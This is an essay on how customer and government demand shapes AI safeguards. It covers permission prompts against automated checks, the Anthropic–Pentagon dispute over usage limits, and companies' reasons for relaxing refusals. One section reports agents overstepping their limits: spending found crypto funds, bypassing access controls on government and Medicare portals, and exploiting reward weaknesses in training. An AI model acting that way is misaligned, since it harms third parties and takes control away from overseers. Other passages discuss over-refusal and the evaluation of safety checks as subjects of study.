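Respondents' desire to delegate rose with their trust in the agent and the savings they expected. After adjusting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no significant drop when a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about. Concern for strangers is unlikely to make more difference, though the survey didn't ask about them.

Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should work. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many of them wanted a person to stay involved. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8 percent of the usable answers included an explicit right to review, approve or overrule, while 48 percent were requests for the AI to carry out the task itself. Some people may have taken the right to approve for granted, since the question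 didn't mention it.

Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an agent, and on nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts judged technically necessary. People who say this in a survey may still click "don't ask again" when they are busy.

### Did customers' permissions cause the incidents of 2026?

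The best-known agent incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies, where no customer had set the permissions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one test, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, after reasoning that the funds were effectively abandoned. Another model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes cases from the training and testing of unreleased models.

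The Australian case also involved an internal agent doing OpenAI's own work. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September.

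After checking 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises they had been told were simulations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had run the tests without the safeguards it uses on its public models, so that it could measure the models' full ability. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour.

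Customers may have contributed indirectly. They want agents that keep going when a tool fails, and a company that rewards finished tasks in training may also reward forbidden ways of finishing them. OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face found that models in one training run had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The link to demand is a conjecture, because a company could make this mistake whatever its customers wanted.

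The incidents are still a warning for customers who rely on isolation instead of approval. Anthropic's test environment had an open connection that nobody had noticed, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs. A business that leaves an agent unattended in a sandbox depends on whoever built the sandbox to have secured it, and most businesses have less security expertise than these two companies.

Evidence from everyday use is thinner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judges that most of the 24 cases from public documents in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of these 24 cases and an OpenAI post supplied the other three, so the list reflects which companies publish such cases. Real use can also mean use by a company's own staff. For instance, Anthropic's internal log records that an agent uploaded an engineer's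 login token to an internal computing cluster.

### Fewer checks that work better

Constant permission prompts may protect people less than they appear to. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise without knowing what the study measured. During the exercise, the researchers replaced an ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

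The testers became less careful over a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Human review added almost nothing to the automated check, since the testers caught just six commands that auto mode would have allowed. But they were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read the prompts more carefully.

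Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, such harm would be more common in auto mode overall if auto mode sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. People may also choose different modes for different work, which could account for some of the difference.

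Better checks could still lead to more harm if they encourage people to use agents much more. In the experiment, 86 percent of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11 percent got past auto mode. At those rates, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than the testers did only if its users encountered nearly eight times as many. One developer has a large margin before reaching that point, but a company that replaces a single supervised agent with dozens of unattended ones has less.

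People seem to think harder when asked about something that matters. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of these plans because they want the job done differently rather than because they see danger, but the rejections show that people read the plans. An agent could therefore ask for approval of its plan and of any irreversible step, and leave routine commands to an automated check.

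Some buyers have chosen automated checks for safety as well as speed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off checks altogether. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing the checks require, which removed one reason to avoid them.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams. The change tightened oversight of Claude's actions for users who would otherwise have approved everything, but loosened it for those who had read each request. Anthropic had called auto mode arguably a step backwards for careful reviewers, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The new default may have the least effect on the riskiest users, those who have already switched off their checks, because it does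 not override their settings. At most, they see one message offering the change.

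## Defence and intelligence agencies against usage limits

Armies and intelligence agencies want AI for work that providers forbid to almost everyone else, such as breaking into foreign networks. The leading American AI companies have loosened their rules on such work since 2024. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but keeping two of them led to a court fight with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The department tried to punish Anthropic in ways that no private customer could.

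### Earlier changes to military policies

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the news site The Intercept reported that the company had deleted the phrase. OpenAI still banned developing weapons and harming people, but said that some national security work fitted its mission, citing a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. DARPA was a partner rather than a major customer, and OpenAI's first large defence contract came 17 months later. The company may have been preparing for future buyers, but no known buyer had demanded the change.

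Buyers' influence is clearer in Anthropic's case. In June 2024, the company announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. These exceptions made sense only if agencies wanted to buy access to Claude. The US defence department began using Claude that year, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

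In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development. They did not mention any customer, but Google already sold cloud services to the Pentagon and had a commercial reason to want more of its business.

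In the summer of 2025, the department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The agreements came too late to have caused the policy changes, but the companies' hope of winning them may have contributed.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

By January 2026, the department's version of Anthropic's usage policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

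Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The limits were contract terms, and Anthropic would learn of a breach only if someone told it.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop two. It had therefore loosened its terms considerably through ordinary bargaining before anyone threatened the company.

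On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would now contradict department-wide policy. But negotiations continued by email. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Under Secretary Emil Michael and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

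### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised technology out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

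Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic while writing the four-page risk assessment behind the designation.

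The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the government had never publicly designated a company under one of the two laws. It had publicly used the other only once, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and only for contracts with intelligence agencies.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

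### Two laws and two rulings

Each law sent disputes to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court ruled for the department in September.

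| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Other measures in dispute | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
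| Anthropic's chance to respond | Unlawfully denied | Fair |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

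In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed the kind of risk the Act covers. He noted that Anthropic admits building in restrictions that stop Claude from doing certain tasks. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's rivals. The department would still have to find that excluding them was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

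Critics say the majority read the Act too broadly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words described different threats. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* argues that Congress preferred reducing risks to banning suppliers outright.

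Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the Act did not authorise the department's action, so she did not need to decide whether the action also violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In Clearinghouse's summary, she argues that Anthropic "did" meet the definition of a supply chain risk, but the word "not" is probably missing. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

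The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place throughout that time, and nobody in the department had called them a security risk until the dispute became public. She also cited Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance".

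Timing alone can't settle the question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Two days earlier, Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term, which supports the majority's view. But the threat followed weeks of press coverage, and Michael complained in his risk assessment about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin's view. The clearest test would have been a company that refused the same term but said nothing in public.

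Neither ruling cancels the other, because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panels that had sided with the government.

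### The department's case

Voters and Congress can hold elected leaders accountable for how the military fights, but not Anthropic's executives. The department argues that a supplier who can forbid lawful operations is taking part in military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, but an officer under attack may not have time to do so.

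A commander and a company might also disagree about what a limit on lethal autonomous warfare covers, since modern weapons already automate some steps between detecting a target and firing. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits covered an actual overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

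A buyer also can't inspect an AI model as it would a radio. Government lawyers told Lin that such models are too vast and opaque, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, similarly argues that her ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

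The incidents behind these fears look less serious in Lin's account. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in it. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

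Anthropic also couldn't switch Claude off in the middle of a mission. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. It can only supply a replacement, which the department tests and approves first. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than other AI models, so the remaining question was whether they trusted the company.

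An "all lawful uses" clause would have removed only part of the uncertainty. It changes what the contract permits, but it doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. The government's lawyers said they would have worried about secret changes whatever the contract allowed, so Lin inferred that signing would not have protected Anthropic. Even so, if Anthropic had signed, the department would have known what the company had agreed to and would have had a legal remedy if the model didn't perform as agreed.

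### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that the limits came from knowledge of how Claude fails, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing military decisions. Testing had convinced the company that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where an error may kill the wrong people. To use invented figures, a system that misidentifies one target in 200 would hit five wrong targets in 1,000 strikes. A person who checked each strike and caught four of the five errors would cut that to one.

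However, human approval may help less than this suggests. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Soldiers deciding whether to fire would probably pay much closer attention, but they may have only seconds.

Both sides relied on the unpredictability of AI. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He saw this as a reason to let the department exclude the supplier, while Anthropic used the same weakness to argue for keeping people in control of weapons. If models become reliable enough, this argument for a limit on autonomous weapons will no longer hold.

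The argument about surveillance applies even if the AI works as intended, though Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Analysts once had time to study only a few people closely, but an AI system could combine such records into profiles of millions. Every step might be lawful, in which case a contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow the profiling. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the department and other agencies already collect.

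The strongest reply is that Congress should close any gap in the law, because a company's rule binds only its own customers and can change at the next negotiation. Whether buyers may fairly demand that the law be the only limit is a separate question. In the meantime, Anthropic's limits had some practical value, but only for work the department could not give to another supplier.

### What rival companies accepted

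OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract extracts OpenAI published were narrower than that summary. They barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department could change its policy, though OpenAI said the contract bound the department to the rules in force at signing. After public criticism, they added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

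The department accepted a written limit on surveillance from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's version refers to existing law and covers only intentional use. The department may also have objected less to the limit itself than to letting a supplier decide when it applied.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and assigns staff with security clearance to the work. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. He was criticising a competitor, but his own company had less technical control because it couldn't see how the department used Claude.

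Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its models be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. In May, the department announced agreements with a wider group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, for lawful use on classified networks.

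| Company | Uses the department may make | Known limits | Company's means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms it offered | Most military and intelligence work | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | Contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where existing rules require it | Contract, safety software and cleared staff |
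| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | A statement against mass surveillance and against weapons without appropriate oversight | No veto over lawful decisions |
| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | None announced | None announced |

The public knows these contracts mostly from extracts and leaks, so other limits may exist. Trained refusals may also remain even where contractual limits have been removed. But Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, so technical safeguards could weaken too.

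Hegseth could risk giving Anthropic an ultimatum partly because other companies were willing to sell to the military. An army needs only one supplier that permits the uses it wants, and unlike a criminal, it can hire that supplier openly and pay it hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for the two purposes it opposed, but couldn't prevent the military from using other companies' models for them.

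Employees of the rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### A customer's power and a state's power

Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic never denied the department that right. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. It went much further:

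| Measure | Could a private customer do this? | Status after the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude | Yes | Lawful |
| Keep Claude out of subcontractors' work for the department | Yes, through its contracts | Lawful under the 2018 Act |
| Forbid contractors any dealings with Anthropic | Only by threatening to drop them | Blocked |
| Order every federal agency to stop using Claude | No | Largely blocked |
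| Officially label Anthropic a security risk | No | Struck down under the 2010 law, upheld under the 2018 Act |
| Force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | No | Threatened, not attempted |

Lin drew the same distinction. American courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it acts as a sovereign. She held that the measures against Anthropic were sovereign acts because they reached far beyond the department's own contracts and made a public example of it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

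The two courts reached different results, but both accepted that the department could stop using a supplier. Lin said the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and Katsas wrote that free speech rights did not force it to continue a contract it considered dangerous. They disagreed about whether an official finding of risk was a reasonable way to stop buying or a punishment. Such a finding has effects beyond the loss of a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about which conduct could get them excluded.

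By Anthropic's estimate, the state's measures put far more revenue at risk than the department could have withheld as a customer. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the punishment threatened at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. Anthropic made this estimate to win a lawsuit, and it left out any gain from consumers who switched to Claude in support.

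Because of these threats, the agreements that other companies signed after February are poor evidence of how ordinary customer demand affects safeguards. Google and the others may have wanted the revenue, agreed with the policy, or feared the same treatment. Commercial or political motives better explain OpenAI's change in 2024 and Google's in 2025, because both came before anyone had made such a threat.

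Anthropic's strongest protection may have been the quality of its models. In April, it briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and Amodei and the White House discussed working together. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The department nevertheless reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

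## When AI companies say customers asked for it

Although the lawsuits over Claude put the Pentagon's demands on the public record, outsiders usually have no evidence beyond the company's own statement when an AI company says ordinary customers wanted looser safeguards. The company knows its customers best, but it also chooses which of their wishes to mention. In the main cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably right that many customers were annoyed. But neither said how widespread the demand for looser safeguards was, and both had their own commercial reasons for loosening them.

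### The companies' statements

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT's mental health restrictions had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users" who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI would relax them and, in December, "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. He linked this to a principle of treating adults like adults. A month earlier, Quartz had reported that he described this as a phrase OpenAI used internally. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that people should have a lot of freedom to use AI "in the ways that they want" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

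OpenAI gave a similar reason in March 2026 for updating ChatGPT's most-used model. It wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that it had "heard feedback" that the previous version sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1 took steps towards "addressing the feedback we've received from customers" on price, data retention and safeguards.

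Other companies have explained looser rules without mentioning customers. In April 2025, Meta said its Llama 4 models refused less than 2 percent of the time on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It presented the change as a way to remove bias. Google cited global competition when it dropped its weapons pledge.

### How much demand there was

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these statements how many people complained or what share of customers they represented. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and reported 22.5 percent fewer hallucinations with web search and 9.6 percent fewer without. It gave no such figure for refusals, saying only that the model "significantly" reduced unnecessary ones.

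There is some outside evidence of demand for intimate chatbots. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. But the survey came from a counselling company, which has an interest in the subject, and a romantic relationship is not the same as erotica.

Anthropic's explanation has better support, because some customers had refused to use Fable 5 over its data-storage rule. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic did, but its announcement doesn't say whether lost revenue was the reason.

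### Whether customers asked for what they got

OpenAI illustrated its March update by comparing how the old and new models answered a request for trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The old model declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offered general physics. The new one agreed immediately and asked for the target distance and bow details to calculate figures such as the launch angle. OpenAI describes the improvement as removing a lengthy preamble, but the new model also offers a calculation that the old one withheld, which is more than users requested if they only complained that ChatGPT was preachy.

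OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model also failed safety tests on prohibited sexual content more often than its two predecessors, and tests on self-harm more often than GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI built these tests from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. A live trial found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. It did not say that reducing refusals had caused the worse results. Complaints about needless refusals don't show that customers wanted a model that handles self-harm less safely.

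In his October post, Altman also went beyond the complaint he described. OpenAI could have relaxed the mental health restrictions for most users without offering erotica, as he acknowledged with the phrase "even more."

### Reasons of their own

In August 2025, an interviewer asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. After a five-second pause, he said that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recounts the exchange, in which he also said that some short-term choices would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with the company's long-term goals. Two months later he announced erotica for ChatGPT. This didn't strictly contradict his answer, because written erotica is not the same as an avatar. But he evidently knew that sexual content could increase usage, and xAI's Grok already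 had a sexualised character. Respect for adults and the wish to grow both favoured the change, so we can't tell from his explanation which mattered more.

Anthropic also had reasons to please customers that September. Axios noted that many people expected the company to file for its stock-market listing within weeks, and Constellation Research described rivals forcing prices down. Anthropic's explanation could still be true, since companies often act on complaints because ignoring them costs money.

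Customers can also influence a safeguard before anyone complains about it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explaining why the company had prepared the protections early: "We really don't want to impact customers." A company that must finish its safeguards before a launch loses sales if they are late, so in this respect demand sped up safety work.

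But it also made the safeguards narrower. Kaplan said that some misuse involving biological weapons might kill people but would probably not cause a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block all of it. Perrigo attributes this to the company's wish to keep Claude as helpful as rival models.

### Popular requests that companies refused

Demand alone does not decide what companies loosen, because they also turn down popular requests. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic still sent requests for simulated break-ins to weaker models, and the model's cybersecurity filter remained more likely to interrupt users than the one on Opus 5. Anthropic also stopped letting new developer accounts edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, because people had used this feature to copy the model. It expects that extending the change to everyone will disrupt software for a small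 number of customers.

OpenAI twice delayed the erotica feature it had announced for December, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed it, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's age-checking software mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. At that rate, about 12 million of its 100 million weekly underage users would get through. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

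Nothing suggests that adults wanted erotica less in March than in October, so demand can't explain why OpenAI first promised the feature and then dropped it. The objections and the age check's failures explain the reversal better.

Microsoft refused from the start to offer erotica. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI division, said in October 2025 that it was "just not a service we're going to provide". He considered sexualised chatbots dangerous, partly because he worried about AI that seems conscious. The refusal probably cost Microsoft little, since it earns most of its money from businesses and owned a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use is stronger evidence of principle, because the company stood to lose a great deal.

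### Wants that the product creates

"Customers wanted it" is a weaker defence if the company created the want. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. If people want something only because a company makes and promotes it, supplying it may not leave them better off than if they had never wanted it.

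Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that people learn almost all their wants from others, apart from basic ones such as food and shelter. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one, yet literature still matters. Hayek accepted that producers influence tastes but denied that any single producer determines them, because rivals compete for the same customers.

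The users who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o wanted a personality that OpenAI had created, partly by training on users' approval. Galbraith's argument implies that their attachment is poor evidence that the model was good for them. The same applies to Chai's companion app, where training a chatbot to keep people talking made more of them come back. Hayek's reply is also partly right, because the comfort people got from GPT-4o was real, even though their wish for it began with the product.

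His point about competition is less convincing here, because a person attached to a particular chatbot can't get the same relationship from a rival, whereas a reader who tires of one novelist can try another. 404 Media reports that Amanda Askell, who works on the philosophical side of alignment at Anthropic, said AI romance worried her more than AI erotica because it could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". A habit deserves more suspicion if people would reject it once they learned how the company had encouraged it, or if they can't give it up without distress.

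Companies can also create the demand for looser safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew would frustrate legitimate users, and later narrowed it. The users' complaints were still justified, as Hayek would say, but Anthropic's own choice of filter had caused them. Any company that launches with an overly broad filter can later present its correction as a concession to customers.

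### What demand can excuse

A company that says customers asked for a change may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "We loosened the filter because customers complained." | The company had already decided to do it. |
| Justification | "Loosening it was right, because it helped customers." | It harmed other people more than it helped customers. |
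| Shifting blame | "If it did harm, the customers are to blame." | The company knew the risk and could have refused. |

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin drew a related distinction between justifications and excuses. Someone who justifies an action accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. Altman's statements about adult freedom are mainly justifications. They would become excuses if OpenAI used them to deny responsibility for harm it could have foreseen.

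Demand is usually a poor excuse, because a company that stands to lose some sales can still say no. A threat to the company's survival would be a better excuse, and so would deception, such as a customer lying about why it needed a filter removed. Anthropic made no excuse when it apologised for Fable 5's hidden limit. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). A company that loosens a filter at customers' request has also made a tradeoff if the change proves harmful.

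The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues in *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021) that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on that person's own relation to it, not on how responsible anyone else is. By this argument, a company does not reduce its own blame by blaming customers. Kaiserman calls the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed amount to share out the "pie fallacy". Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he denied that responsibility is like a bucket that empties as people take from it.

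Responsibility for harm can't be a fixed amount split equally between a company and the customers who asked for a change, because a company doesn't become less blameworthy by having more customers who want something dangerous. Suppose one customer asks a provider to remove a filter, the provider knows the danger and agrees, and a stranger suffers harm. Under an equal split, the provider would bear half the responsibility. If ten customers had made the same request, its share would fall to one-eleventh, although it had made the same decision with the same knowledge.

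Compensation is a fixed sum. If the stranger is owed $11 million, every dollar a customer pays reduces what the provider owes. People may think of blame the same way because courts often have to divide compensation. But dividing it doesn't mean that each party did only a fraction of a wrong, so customers may deserve blame for their part without the provider deserving any less.

### Serving adults who know their own needs

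The best defence of a company that follows demand is that adults usually know their own needs better than the company does. A novelist may want a sex scene, and a patient may want a frank answer about a drug. Refusing for the customer's own good is paternalism, and the executives of a few companies have no mandate to impose their tastes on more than a billion people. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

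This is a good argument for answering the archer and for removing lectures from harmless replies. It doesn't apply to a pathogen filter, which is meant to protect strangers rather than the customer. Altman accepted this limit when he said that OpenAI would still not allow content that harms others. He also made an exception for users in a mental health crisis, whose immediate wishes may conflict with their long-term goals.

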